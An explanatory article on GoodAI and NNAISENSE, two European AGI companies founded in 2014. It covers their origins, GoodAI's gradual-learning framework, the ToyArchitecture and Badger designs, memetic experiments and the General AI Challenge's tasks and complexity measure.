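# GoodAI and NNAISENSE: two European AGI companies founded in 2014

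## What were GoodAI and NNAISENSE, and what did they set out to do?

GoodAI and NNAISENSE are two small European companies that started in 2014 with the same stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across a wide range of tasks. GoodAI is based in Prague. Marek Rosa, the head of a successful video games studio there, launched it with $10 million of his own money. NNAISENSE, pronounced like "nascence", is based in Lugano, in southern Switzerland. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who pioneered neural networks with memory, founded it with four colleagues, and it later raised venture capital.

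Neither company has built AGI, and both have turned to more specific work. GoodAI presented an autonomous drone project in November 2025 and reported a second prototype in June 2026 (GoodAI, 2026). NNAISENSE now develops models for investing. The German asset manager ACATIS announced in October 2025 that it had bought the whole company (ACATIS, 2025). ACATIS's *Investment report May 2026* (2026) covers a new fund that uses NNAISENSE's models to choose its 50 securities.

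### General AI, narrow AI and machines that learn

A narrow AI system handles one kind of problem, such as recognising faces or driving a car. It may do so very well but be useless at anything else. In a 2016 Radio Prague interview, *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1*, Rosa said such systems could not carry knowledge from one domain to another, ask a person for clarification, or learn gradually, "one skill on top of another". An AGI would do all of this. GoodAI also calls its goal "general AI" or "human-level AI" and treats the terms as equivalent, although a system could in principle be general without being as capable as a person.

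Both companies worked mainly with neural networks, which are mathematical functions made up of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, transforms the sum and passes the result on. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples and measuring the error in its output. It then uses a calculation called backpropagation to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

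A basic network of this kind handles each input separately, so it is poorly suited to speech or steering a car, where the meaning of each input depends on earlier ones. At each time step *t*, a recurrent neural network computes a new state from the current input and its own previous state, h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1)), so traces of earlier inputs can persist. In practice, the error signal tended to shrink as the training program carried it back through the time steps, so the network learned little about events far in the past.

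One remedy was long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. Its memory cells can hold their contents over many steps, and learned gates control when information enters a cell and when it affects the output. In Schmidhuber's words, it can learn to "put the important stuff in memory and ignore the unimportant stuff". Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the companies using LSTM by early 2017, according to an investor's press release, *Alma Mundi Ventures invests in AI startup Nnaisense* (PR Newswire).

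GoodAI's first two public demonstrations used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Rosa (2015), in *Announcing GoodAI*, described an agent that learned the video game Pong from only the pixels on the screen and a reward signal, and another that played a maze game in which it had to complete several actions before reaching its goal. The maze game is harder because the reward comes late, and the agent has to find out which of its earlier moves led to it.

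NNAISENSE combined the two techniques in a demonstration with the carmaker Audi. Engineers used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to park a simulated car using raw camera images. They then transferred the network to a physical model car, where it controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes.

### The field in 2014

Neural networks were fashionable in the 1950s, then marginal in computer science for decades. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 profile of Schmidhuber, *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*, attributes their revival to a greater supply of data and computing power. The internet produced large enough training sets, and the graphics chips in gaming computers were well suited to the arithmetic. In 2012 neural networks became good at recognising images and speech. Schmidhuber's own group had won computer vision contests with deep networks in 2011,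 and it won a medical imaging contest in 2012. These successes drew "enormous interest from industry", according to the biography in CERN's *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*.

That interest extended to the researchers themselves. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company working on general AI, for about $500 million, fifty times what Rosa started GoodAI with. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had been a doctoral student in Schmidhuber's group. Daan Wierstra, the company's fourth member, and other DeepMind staff came from the same group. IDSIA, the Lugano institute that had trained them, reported this in its notice *Google acquires the AI company DeepMind*.

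Schmidhuber gave Bloomberg Businessweek a practical reason for having a company alongside a university laboratory. The company could pay his former students private-sector rates for ambitious projects, and so keep them in Lugano when firms such as DeepMind offered more lucrative work. Its goal of building AGI was a much older ambition of his.

Rosa, by contrast, had money but no laboratory, and had to assemble a research team in a city that many specialists would not move to. By 2015 he was considering opening offices elsewhere in Europe to recruit them.

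### GoodAI: a games studio's research project

Rosa began as a programmer and founded Keen Software House, an independent games developer in Prague. Its great success was *Space Engineers*, in which players design and build structures and spacecraft. The game had sold more than two million copies when ASM published his speaker biography, *Marek Rosa*, which says the studio's success let him fund GoodAI himself.

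The AI team started inside the studio in January 2014, and Rosa said little about it in public for over a year. *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment* (Rosa, 2015) described the team in April 2015, when it had 15 computer scientists and engineers. Rosa planned to double the team and move it into a sister company, because potential business partners might find it confusing to deal with a games developer. GoodAI was announced on July 7, 2015.

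A free program called Brain Simulator came with it. Users could assemble an "artificial brain" from modules for functions such as image recognition, working memory and prediction. Rosa intended to connect the program to his games, where players would train a character, such as a peasant in *Medieval Engineers*, by rewarding it, punishing it or letting it imitate them. He argued that this would make the games more fun and give the researchers millions of teachers.

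Just over a year after the announcement, Rosa (2016) restated the goal more urgently in *GoodAI One Year Later*. The mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible" in order "to help humanity and understand the universe". He counted 30 researchers, but GoodAI, in a later history of the company, puts its August 2016 research team at 20.

Rosa was in a hurry because of what he expected the technology to do. In April 2015 he argued, roughly, that if engineers built a computer with the cognitive ability of a smart human, they could ask it to improve its own hardware and software, and the improved version could repeat the process. Its ability would grow exponentially, and soon it could take over invention, including finding cures for diseases and ways to travel further into space. On this view, work on any single scientific problem is less valuable than work on the machine that could solve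 them all. The argument depends on each improvement making the next one easier, or at least no harder, but Rosa gave no reason to expect exponential growth.

He was fairly cautious about timing at first. The April 2015 post put human-level intelligence at "10+ years", which makes ten years the minimum. Radio Prague reported the next year that GoodAI hoped to achieve its goals in "as little as 10 years", which is the same number but sounds much more hopeful.

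Rosa also had more doubts about deep learning than his choice of tools might suggest. In a much later interview, *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life* (Kabát, 2024), he said he had founded GoodAI to do basic research because he was not convinced that deep learning would lead to AGI.

### NNAISENSE: a company out of a research institute

NNAISENSE came from the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA). Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian who had made a fortune from the artichoke liqueur Cynar, gave millions of dollars to create the institute in Lugano in 1988. He dreamed of a utopia in which intelligent machines did the labour. Schmidhuber was one of the institute's early recruits and later its scientific director. The Swiss start-up directory startup.ch dates NNAISENSE's founding to September 2014.

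Schmidhuber founded NNAISENSE with Faustino Gomez, Jan Koutník, Jonathan Masci and Bas Steunebrink. Schmidhuber became president and Gomez chief executive. A later organisation chart in The Org's *NNAISENSE* lists Schmidhuber, no longer president, as chief scientist and Masci as chief scientist for deep learning. Greater Zurich Area, a Swiss investment promotion agency, reported that Steunebrink's title was Director of Artificial General Intelligence. Bloomberg Businessweek called Schmidhuber's four colleagues his former students, which is imprecise for Gomez. Machine Design's *Faustino Gomez* records that he received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2003 and then joined IDSIA as a postdoctoral researcher.

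Schmidhuber and Rosa had similar ambitions, which both dated to about the age of 15. Rosa gave that age in AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016). Schmidhuber was 15 "or so", according to his biography, when he planned to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. Like Rosa, he saw AGI as a route to the rest of science. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that physics was fundamental, but that one could go a step further and "build a better physicist".

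Schmidhuber thought more was already known than Rosa did. "We have lots of the basic puzzle pieces already," he said in 2018, when NNAISENSE had 25 employees, and he expected that it would "only take a small team like ours to make an AGI". He was vaguer about timing, and spoke of a "not-so-distant future" in which people could teach a little robot to assemble a smartphone by showing and telling it how. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he would not commit to five years for future robots but did not expect a wait of "many decades".

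The company's own aim is a little harder to establish, because its description of itself changed. CERN's biography describes NNAISENSE as building "the first practical general purpose AI". A recruitment profile, DataCareer's *NNAISENSE*, mentions both neural networks for perception and automation and an "ultimate goal of marketing general-purpose AIs". The startup.ch profile shares much of that wording, but it describes the company as formed to build neural networks for inspecting, modelling and controlling industrial processes, and it omits the ultimate goal. The DataCareer profile mentions three years of partnerships with industry and the startup.ch profile five, which would date them to around 2017 and 2019. The earlier profile is better evidence of what the founders wanted, and it agrees with what Schmidhuber was telling journalists.

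However, the founders planned from the start to do commercial work alongside pure research, and sought partnerships in manufacturing, health and finance. Schmidhuber saw no conflict between the two. In 2018 he complained that most of the profit in AI came from marketing, and said the real money would come from "machines building machines". Working for factories would therefore bring in revenue and also advance the company's goal.

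### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

| Date | Company | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | GoodAI | Rosa starts an AI team inside Keen Software House | Rosa |
| September 2014 | NNAISENSE | Five researchers from IDSIA found the company in Lugano | startup.ch |
| July 2015 | GoodAI | Rosa announces the company and releases Brain Simulator | Rosa |
| December 2016 | NNAISENSE | A model Audi parks itself at the NIPS research conference | PR Newswire |
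| January 2017 | NNAISENSE | Alma Mundi Ventures announces its investment | PR Newswire |
| February 2017 | GoodAI | The General AI Challenge, a public contest, opens | GoodAI |
| December 2017 | NNAISENSE | The company wins Learning to Run, a contest in controlling a simulated body | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| January 2018 | GoodAI | A second contest round opens, on the race to build AI | GoodAI |
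| December 2018 | NNAISENSE | A German technology group invests | startup.ch |
| December 2019 | GoodAI | Researchers publish the Badger architecture for lifelong learning | GoodAI |
| August 2020 | GoodAI | A grants programme for outside researchers opens | GoodAI |
| August 2022 | NNAISENSE | The company releases a software library of evolutionary algorithms | startup.ch |
| November 2022 | GoodAI | Work turns to large language models and a game that uses them | GoodAI |
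| February 2024 | GoodAI | The company releases a test of long-term memory in AI agents | GoodAI |
| October 2025 | NNAISENSE | ACATIS announces its purchase of the company | ACATIS |
| November 2025 | GoodAI | The company presents Prometheus, its drone project | GoodAI |
| May 2026 | NNAISENSE | ACATIS prepares to launch a fund that uses the company's models | ACATIS |
| June 2026 | GoodAI | Engineers finish the second Prometheus prototype | GoodAI |

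## How did GoodAI think general intelligence could be built?

GoodAI published its theory of intelligence in November 2016, almost three years after Rosa started the team. Two designs for a working agent followed, ToyArchitecture in March 2019 and Badger that December. Both divide the agent into small modules called experts. In ToyArchitecture, each expert learns to predict its own part of the agent's surroundings. In Badger, all the experts run the same program and learn by exchanging messages.

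### Intelligence as search

*A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) describes intelligence as a tool that searches for solutions to problems. An agent in a complicated environment has far too many possible actions to try them all, so it needs shortcuts, which the paper calls skills. A skill is any assumption about a problem that narrows the search, makes it more varied and points it towards promising areas. Detecting an edge in an image and using language are both skills. The definition is so broad that almost anything useful to an agent qualifies, which makes the theory hard to test.

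On this view, some of the most useful skills help the agent acquire more skills. In gradual learning, the agent uses what it has already learned to learn new things faster. The framework's example is a newborn child who has to get to an airport. She has almost no chance of getting there by trying out movements. If she first learns to crawl, then to walk and open doors, the problem becomes much easier. Her parents can teach her these skills without knowing that she will ever need to go to an airport.

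For example, suppose a task takes 20 actions in the right order, with four options at each step. The task has 4^20 possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. If the agent first learns four skills of five actions each, it has to try at most 4 × 4^5 = 4,096 sequences to learn them, and then at most 4^4 = 256 to put them in order.

However, somebody has to choose the skills and tell the agent when it has learned one. Rosa and Feyereisl call this guided learning, and the School for AI was GoodAI's plan for providing it. The company was building a simulated "toy world" with simplified physics and a simple language, where a teacher would take an agent through an ordered curriculum. The agent would start with only a few hard-coded abilities. It would learn simple, general skills from direct error signals before it learned specific facts, such as the capital of the Czech Republic. Once the agent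 understood enough language, the teacher could mostly replace the error signals with instructions, and the agent could explore more by itself. In the last stage, it would reach human-level ability and continue to improve itself.

GoodAI therefore had to design the agent and its lessons together. A good curriculum can make up for a simpler agent, so it looked for the combination that took the least total effort. Because GoodAI required agents to learn gradually, it also considered chess unsolved. A program that learns chess in isolation has no earlier skills to build on and learns nothing that helps with the next task.

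Programmers were supposed to write certain abilities into the agent before its first lesson, including the capacity for gradual learning itself, but nobody knew how to do that. Rosa and Feyereisl acknowledged that this was a very difficult problem, since an agent has to work out what knowledge to transfer, when and how. They also acknowledged other weaknesses. Teaching might take an infeasible amount of labour. They had no measure of how complex a task was, so they could not say whether one curriculum was better than another. An agent might also keep using a skill it had learned and never discover a more efficient one, like a child who always walks and never finds out that she could fly.

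The framework contains no experiments. Rosa and Feyereisl cite other researchers' findings that networks can learn faster from an ordered series of examples. These findings support using curricula in particular tasks, but do not come close to showing that a curriculum could lead to human-level AI. GoodAI soon made gradual learning the subject of a public contest, and its researchers started developing their own architecture.

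### ToyArchitecture: a hierarchy of experts

Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues (2019), in *ToyArchitecture*, tried to combine as many requirements of general intelligence as they could in one simple system. They called it a toy because they gave up some performance so that researchers could inspect and understand what it had learned. The design assumes that the world is hierarchical, with events mostly affecting what is close to them in space and time, and small patterns combining into larger ones. Each expert at the bottom of the system's hierarchy therefore sees only a small part of the input, while experts higher up work with summaries that cover larger areas and longer periods.

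Each expert goes through the following steps:

1. It compares its current input, o(t), with a fixed number of typical inputs, called cluster centres, and picks the nearest. The chosen cluster is its hidden state, x(t). The expert finds its centres with k-means, a standard method that moves each centre to the average of the inputs closest to it.
2. It keeps a list of short sequences of clusters and how often each has occurred. From the last few clusters it estimates which sequence it is in and which cluster will come next. This step runs only when the cluster changes, so a long stretch of similar inputs counts as one event.
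3. It combines the past, present and predicted clusters into a summary, y(t), which becomes an input for the experts in the layer above.
4. It sends context and goals to the experts below. The context consists of its current cluster and its predictions. The goals are the rewards it expects if its own next input falls into each of its clusters. An expert that receives goals weights these rewards by its chance of bringing them about, adds any rewards it knows of itself, and chooses what to aim for. At the bottom, experts turn the goals into actions.

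Vítků and colleagues demonstrated the mechanisms on five small tasks:

| Task | Experts | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a video | 1 | 434 frames; 60 clusters | Replays a shortened version from memory |
| Remember spoken numbers, 1 to 9 | 3, in three layers | 80, 50 and 30 clusters | Replays the recording correctly |
| Watch the game Pong | 2, side by side | One screen | One expert represents the paddle and the other the ball |
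| Find a reward on a grid | 2, in two layers | 44 and 5 clusters; 10 runs | Average reward rises with training |
| Drive round a race track | 1 | Camera view plus the last action | Stays on new tracks of the same colours |

The results with spoken numbers are the clearest evidence that the layers are useful. With the bottom expert alone, playback got stuck in a loop of two words. Many of its sequences passed through clusters for near-silence, and its history was too short to predict which number came after a pause. Experts in the layers above had no clusters for silence and kept track of the order of the numbers. When they sent this down as context, the bottom expert predicted correctly.

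On the grid, the lower expert could detect a reward only up to two actions ahead. The upper expert clustered whole sequences from the lower one, so it could detect rewards further ahead, and its goals guided the lower expert until the reward was within range. This depended on finding good clusters. In at least one run, the clusters were poor and the agent had a lot of difficulty. Vítků and colleagues had no general way to prevent this.

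None of these demonstrations used more than three experts, although the theory calls for many experts with overlapping views in each layer. They show that the mechanisms work together on easy problems, but they show little about how a large hierarchy would behave. Vítků and colleagues wrote that the system performed far worse than deep learning. Its main practical limitation was that an expert had no efficient way to make the other experts' summaries more useful to it, as backpropagation does in an ordinary deep network. Gradual learning also remained an open question. A revised version of the paper, *ToyArchitecture* by Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues, appeared in *PLOS ONE* in May 2020, when GoodAI was already working on something quite different.

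### Badger: one policy, many memories

Rosa (2019) wrote that the team had realised it wanted an agent that could adapt quickly to new tasks. The team still had to work out what such an agent should consist of, and whether its parts could be discovered through training. Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2019), in *BADGER*, proposed an answer and named it after the honey badger, which they admired for solving problems well outside its usual environment. Stoffel, a honey badger at a rehabilitation centre in South Africa, inspired them.

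A Badger agent contains many experts, usually small neural networks. They all have the same weights, which define the expert policy, a function that determines what an expert sends to the others and how it updates its memory. Each expert has its own memory, so the same policy can produce different behaviour in each.

Training has two levels. Rosa and colleagues compare the outer loop to generations and the inner loop to a single lifetime. They describe both in words, but simple notation makes the difference clearer. Call the shared policy π and its weights θ. At step t, expert i has a memory h_i(t) and receives some outside input o_i(t), which may be nothing, and some messages M_i(t) from other experts. In the inner loop, every expert computes

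(new memory, new messages) = π_θ(h_i(t), o_i(t), M_i(t)).

The weights θ do not change during the agent's lifetime, so anything it learns in that time has to be in the experts' memories or in the messages passing between them. Feedback on the agent's performance arrives as another input, and the experts have to make use of it themselves.

The outer loop trains the policy. A training program runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures the average loss L(θ), and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

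θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) says how the loss changes with each weight and η is a small step size. An evolutionary method, which tries out variations of the policy and keeps the better ones, could replace this calculation. When the outer loop ends, θ stays fixed and the agent has only its inner loop to learn with.

This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Rosa and colleagues cite its long history, including Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, and add the requirement that many identical experts learn together. They reasoned that a single small policy would not have room to store the solution to every task, so the outer loop would have to find a general way for experts to coordinate, and the experts would have to work out the solutions themselves. They also hoped that the experts could reorganise themselves to adapt faster, a form of the self-improvement that Rosa had been writing about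 since 2015.

The shared policy also led to Badger's central claim, that engineers can in principle give the agent more memory and computing capacity at any time without going back to the outer loop. Each new expert is a copy with the same weights, whereas adding units to a standard neural network generally means more training.

### An example with three experts

A small guessing game shows how experts can learn while their policy stays the same. The rule in this example is handwritten and much simpler than a trained network.

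An agent has to guess a hidden number from 0 to 7. Its guess is the sum of what experts A, B and C contribute. Each expert has an amount and a turn stored in its memory. A has 4 and goes first, B has 2 and goes second, and C has 1 and goes last. Only A receives the error, which is the guess minus the hidden number.

All three experts follow the same rule. On its turn, an expert adds its amount to the guess. Any expert that receives the error sends out a 1 if the guess is too high and a 0 if it is not. If the message is 1, the expert that has just moved takes its amount back. Suppose that the hidden number is 5:

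| Turn | Guess | Error | Message from A | What the expert stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 | A keeps 4 |
| B adds 2 | 6 | +1 | 1 | B takes back 2 |
| C adds 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | C keeps 1 |

The final guess is 4 + 1 = 5. The rule doesn't contain the number 5, so the answer is in the experts' memories of what they kept. With a different hidden number, the same rule would produce different memories. This process is the inner loop. The outer loop would start with random weights and gradually change them over many games until the experts behaved in a useful way like this.

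If a fourth expert holds the amount 8 and goes first, the agent can guess any number up to 15 with no change to the rule. If the fourth expert is instead a copy of C that takes a fourth turn, the agent can reach only 8. The policy can be copied freely, but a new expert helps only as much as its memory adds to what the others already have.

### What the first experiments found

The real guessing game in Rosa and colleagues' experiments had several hidden numbers. In one version, an agent made up of three experts had to guess three numbers. Only one expert received the error, so the other two depended on its messages. When training scored the agent only on its last guess, at step 20, the agent learned to swing its guesses up and down until they hit the targets at that step. When training instead rewarded it for reaching the targets quickly, it moved towards them and stayed there. In both cases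 the agent learned a way of using feedback, since it could not have known the numbers in advance.

A more flexible version used attention, a mechanism that computes how strongly each expert should connect to each possible destination. This let experts choose which output to write to, so the researchers could change how many numbers the agent had to guess. They trained it in stages, first on three numbers, then on six, and finally for 100,000 batches of games with three to six numbers and five to 40 experts. In tests with up to ten numbers, the agent was less accurate outside its training range, but it still did better than one that guessed the same average value for every number.

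The order of training mattered. At first the researchers kept the outputs' "addresses", the codes that experts used to find them, the same for thousands of batches at a time. If they skipped this easy stage, the agent got stuck giving one average value for everything. This is a small piece of evidence for the 2016 idea that agents need a curriculum, although the researchers had to find the right order themselves for a single game.

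Rosa and colleagues reported that extra experts could make training easier. On a related task, the agent's final performance kept improving when they used more experts than it had seen in training. They did not name the task or give numbers for the improvement. Their prototypes had up to about 100 experts, and all worked on toy tasks.

They also wrote that the policies were "most likely coding very task-specific properties" and would not scale beyond the tasks they had trained on. This is a serious limitation, because the argument for a shared policy was that it would be too small to specialise in this way. Training used only guessing games, and nothing prevented the outer loop from storing a strategy for them in the weights. GoodAI's *Internal Badger workshop summary* describes a possible remedy, which was to stop the outer loop from changing any parameters that interact directly with the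 task data. Gradual learning and a test on standard datasets were still on the list of things to demonstrate.

### Does adding experts make the agent better?

Petr Šimánek, who worked with GoodAI and at the Czech Technical University in Prague, examined the problem more closely in *Trainability of Badger* (2020). He gave Micro-Badger, a version with random connections between experts, a harder form of the guessing game. The agent's only feedback was a single value, the average squared error across all the numbers it had to guess.

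Training usually took many thousands of rounds and stalled several times. The agent first guessed zero for everything, then the same nonzero value for everything, and then learned the numbers one at a time. Šimánek attributed this mostly to symmetry. The experts shared an identical policy, which made them easy to copy but also interchangeable at the start. The numbers were interchangeable too, so the training program had many equally good directions and no basis for choosing among them. The agent made progress only after the experts' memories had become less alike.

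When he analyzed larger groups, he found that each additional expert brought less new information than the one before it. Past a certain number, more experts slowed down training without improving the solution. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier report of improvement, since Rosa and colleagues used different versions and tasks. A guessing game may also give a large group little to do. Extra experts might be more useful on a harder problem, but GoodAI would have needed to test them on one to show this.

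GoodAI's *Workshop on Collective Meta-Learning and the Benefits of Deliberation* (2020) describes a workshop with eight external collaborators, including Šimánek and people from Imperial College London, University College London and research companies. Six months after the Badger paper, the participants still listed good scaling as a hypothesis. They asked why communication worked well inside ordinary neural networks "but not necessarily in Badger", and thought that dividing an agent into modules "might be a necessary evil".

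They did see advantages. A modular agent can handle tasks with a varying number of inputs and outputs, such as controlling a robot whose parts can be added or removed, and it might forget less if only some experts are active at a time. But GoodAI also recorded that modular systems were harder to train and could store less with the same resources. Deciding how to divide a task among experts was another problem. Because they had chosen to work with GoodAI, their doubts are more informative than their enthusiasm.

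GoodAI's results were fairly narrow. The shared policy let researchers change the number of experts without retraining, and on some toy tasks a larger group found solutions faster or more accurately. GoodAI had not shown that adding experts let an agent handle a new kind of problem.

Memory was also a problem, because a Badger agent has to keep everything it learns during its lifetime in its experts' internal states. GoodAI's *Learning in Badger experts improves with episodic memory* raised the possibility that even LSTM was insufficient. The researchers experimented with giving experts an episodic memory from which to recall earlier states. The June workshop had a more ambitious target of inner loops lasting millions of steps, but participants doubted that the usual training methods would work at that length.

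### Memetics: learning without an outer loop

Rosa started doing his own experiments on Badger in late 2020, partly because he missed programming. *My experiments with the evolutionary dynamics of sexual selection* (Rosa, 2021) described a version with no outer loop and a single inner loop that never ended. New building blocks would emerge from the interaction of simple ones he had programmed. He began with sexual selection, in which organisms influence evolution by their choice of mates, and planned to try memetic evolution next.

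A meme, in this sense, is a piece of information that spreads because individuals copy it from one another, as people do with songs or techniques. GoodAI's *Memetic experiments for an open ended learning paradigm* explains that genetic evolution has difficulty passing through a stage that makes an organism worse off, because genes have to keep their carriers alive. Memes are less closely tied to survival, so they can accumulate until they become useful. Memes also suited an agent made of experts. GoodAI's *Research diaries* point out that genetic evolution depends on individuals dying, while an agent needs to keep the experts that hold its knowledge. With memes, an expert could pass on what it knew to its neighbours while continuing to work.

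Memetics might have solved the outer loop's main problem by removing the need to train a general policy beforehand. A 2021 experiment tested part of this idea in a population of attention-based neural networks, where agents could choose which messages to exchange while evolution changed their weights. Messages began to spread as memes, which the agents copied accurately while also producing new ones, but only if the agents could exert selection pressure on each other. The memes had very little to do with the tasks that determined which agents did well, and they neither helped nor harmed the agents' ability to learn those tasks.

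The simulations became much larger. GoodAI's *Badger Architecture* describes software that could run 100,000 agents on a graphics chip at more than 30 steps per second. In one simulation, 5,000 agents gathered food and formed groups to survive. The *Research diaries* argued that the system would scale linearly if its experts learned only from their surroundings. This mainly means that doubling the number of experts would roughly double the computation needed, but it would not necessarily make the system more capable.

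In its research roadmap for 2021–2022, GoodAI kept a shared policy and meta-learning in the outer loop, followed by open-ended learning in the inner loop. The company still aimed for the gradual accumulation of skills, which it had made the basis of intelligence in its framework five years earlier.

### Other researchers and the 2022 workshop

By this time GoodAI was presenting Badger as part of a broader interest in collective intelligence. GoodAI helped organise a workshop on collective learning, held on April 29, 2022 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. According to GoodAI's *Open Call for Papers for 2022 ICLR Workshop on Collective Learning* (2021), the other organisers were Mark Sandler and Max Vladymyrov of Google Research and Jitka Čejková of the University of Chemistry and Technology in Prague.

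ICLR's *From Cells to Societies* (2022) describes how cells, brains and animal societies all adapt through local interactions, often without an objective for the whole system. The workshop's organisers wanted to know how artificial systems could do the same. ICLR's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Feyereisl alongside Michael Levin, David Wolpert and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. GoodAI made the stronger claim that "intelligence is collective" in *Building for Intelligence* (2022), and complained that machine learning still mostly trained agents in isolation.

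The workshop shows that researchers outside GoodAI, including some at Google, took the general question seriously, but it did not evaluate Badger. Researchers with GoodAI grants took a more direct interest in Badger. In one project that GoodAI announced in late 2021, Wendelin Böhmer at TU Delft was investigating whether small modules similar to Badger's could learn parts of a task and combine them in unfamiliar situations. Rolando Estrada and Blake Camp planned to use Badger's principles in a system that could keep learning from data with only some of the answers supplied. They called its components "deep artificial neurons", and ICLR's *Poster Session* for the workshop includes a paper on continual learning with components of the same name.

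## What did the General AI Challenge test, and why did no agent win?

In February 2017, three months after publishing its framework, GoodAI opened the General AI Challenge, a planned series of public contests on problems it considered milestones towards general AI. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, Rosa (2017) pledged $5 million in prizes over several years, including $50,000 for the first round. He hoped to reach general AI before the money ran out. He wanted outsiders to speed up the research and try approaches that his own team might not, and he hoped to recruit some of them.

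The first round tested gradual learning, the use of existing skills to learn new ones faster. Contestants had six months to write an agent, which GoodAI would then evaluate on unseen tasks. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* lists two sets of prizes: up to $30,000 for the agents that passed all the tasks in the fewest steps, and up to $20,000 for the most promising ideas, with or without a working agent.

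### Bytes, rewards and a curriculum

The agents had to learn in CommAI-Env, a text-like environment that Baroni, Joulin and colleagues developed at Facebook (*CommAI*, 2017). In the original version, the agent and the environment exchange one bit at a time. GoodAI changed this to one byte, which can take 256 values, so that people could read the exchanges more easily. At each step the agent receives a byte and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and sends back a byte. It gets no other information, not even a signal that one task has ended and another has begun.

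José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who advised the contest, thought the lack of pictures was an advantage. *A blogpost about how the General AI Challenge is different* (Rosa, 2017) quoted his argument that vision would make it harder to measure how much an agent had transferred from one task to another. For example, an agent might have more trouble with the same task in a virtual room whose walls had a new texture than with a slightly different task in the original room.

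Facebook's researchers had supplied a set of "mini-tasks" about strings of letters. For example, the environment sends "description: AB or CD; verify: ABAB." and the agent should answer "true", because the string contains only the permitted pairs. Other tasks add "and" and "not", or require the agent to produce a string that fits a description. An agent that has learned to check strings should need less time to learn to produce them.

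Such a task is easy for a person who can read, but extremely hard for an agent that must first learn what a letter, a word or a question is. GoodAI therefore added simpler "micro-tasks", each meant to teach one skill that the mini-tasks required. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) described three levels of learning in the contest. An agent had to solve a single instance of a task, find a method that worked for every instance of that task, and use what it had learned to pass the next task sooner.

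### One task, step by step

The simplest micro-task shows how these levels fit together. At the start of each instance, the environment picks one symbol at random to be the right reply throughout that instance, then sends the agent symbols from a small alphabet. According to the instructions that the General AI Challenge released with its code, an agent must give ten correct answers in a row to pass an instance.

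Suppose that the alphabet is K, M, R and T, and that the right reply is first R and then T. An agent that tries the symbols in order might do the following:

| Step | Symbol received | Reply | Reward | Correct in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | K | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | K | M | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | M | R | 1 | 1 |
| 4–12 | Any | R | 1 | 10; a new instance begins |
| 13 | R | R | −1 | 0 |
| 14 | K | K | −1 | 0 |
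| 15 | T | M | −1 | 0 |
| 16 | M | T | 1 | 1 |
| 17–25 | Any | T | 1 | 10; the agent passes again |

An agent that had only learned to reply R would get stuck at step 13. This one keeps a reply that earns a reward and otherwise tries another, so it can pass any instance of the task in at most 13 steps, with three wrong replies and ten right ones.

Suppose the right reply in a later task depends on the symbol just received. There are 4^4 = 256 possible rules, so an agent that tested whole rules one by one could take a long time. If it instead reuses its method separately for each of the four incoming symbols, it makes at most 3 × 4 = 12 mistakes.

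Feyereisl and colleagues expressed this kind of saving as a condition. If ϱ is the number of steps an agent needs to pass a task, then an agent that has learned tasks 1 and 2 should need fewer steps for task 3 than the same agent without that experience:

ϱ(agent after tasks 1 and 2, task 3) < ϱ(new agent, task 3).

The paper acknowledged that an agent could meet this condition without having learned gradually. A second condition was meant to rule out catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. After learning task 3, the agent should still pass task 2 in at most *c* times as many steps as before. However, the paper set no value for *c* and let it depend on the agent, so an agent that forgot severely could still meet the condition if *c* was large enough.

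### Measuring the difficulty of a curriculum

GoodAI's framework had no measure of task complexity. Feyereisl and colleagues proposed one from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how natural processes store and process information.

The method begins by grouping histories. Two histories belong to the same "causal state" if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, so an observer who wants to predict the process can forget which of the two occurred. For a task, the history includes both the agent's actions and the environment's outputs, and the probabilities depend on what the agent does next. The smallest model that keeps all the useful distinctions is called an ε-transducer. Its complexity is the Shannon entropy of the causal states,

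C = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the long-run probability of being in state i. Roughly, C is the number of bits of memory needed to keep track of the task. Because it depends on how the agent behaves, Feyereisl and colleagues proposed using its upper bound over all possible behaviour to compare tasks. This bound cannot exceed log₂ of the number of states.

In the four-symbol task, the future depends on which symbol is right and on how many correct answers the agent has given in a row, from 0 to 9. Ignoring the time limits and the agent's uncertainty after each switch, this makes 4 × 10 = 40 states, or at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. A task whose rewards also depended on which of two fixed groups the last symbol came from would have 80 states, or at most 6.3 bits, so it should come later in the curriculum. The models of the two tasks would have a similar structure, and Feyereisl and colleagues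 suggested comparing such models to estimate how much of one task an agent could reuse in the next.

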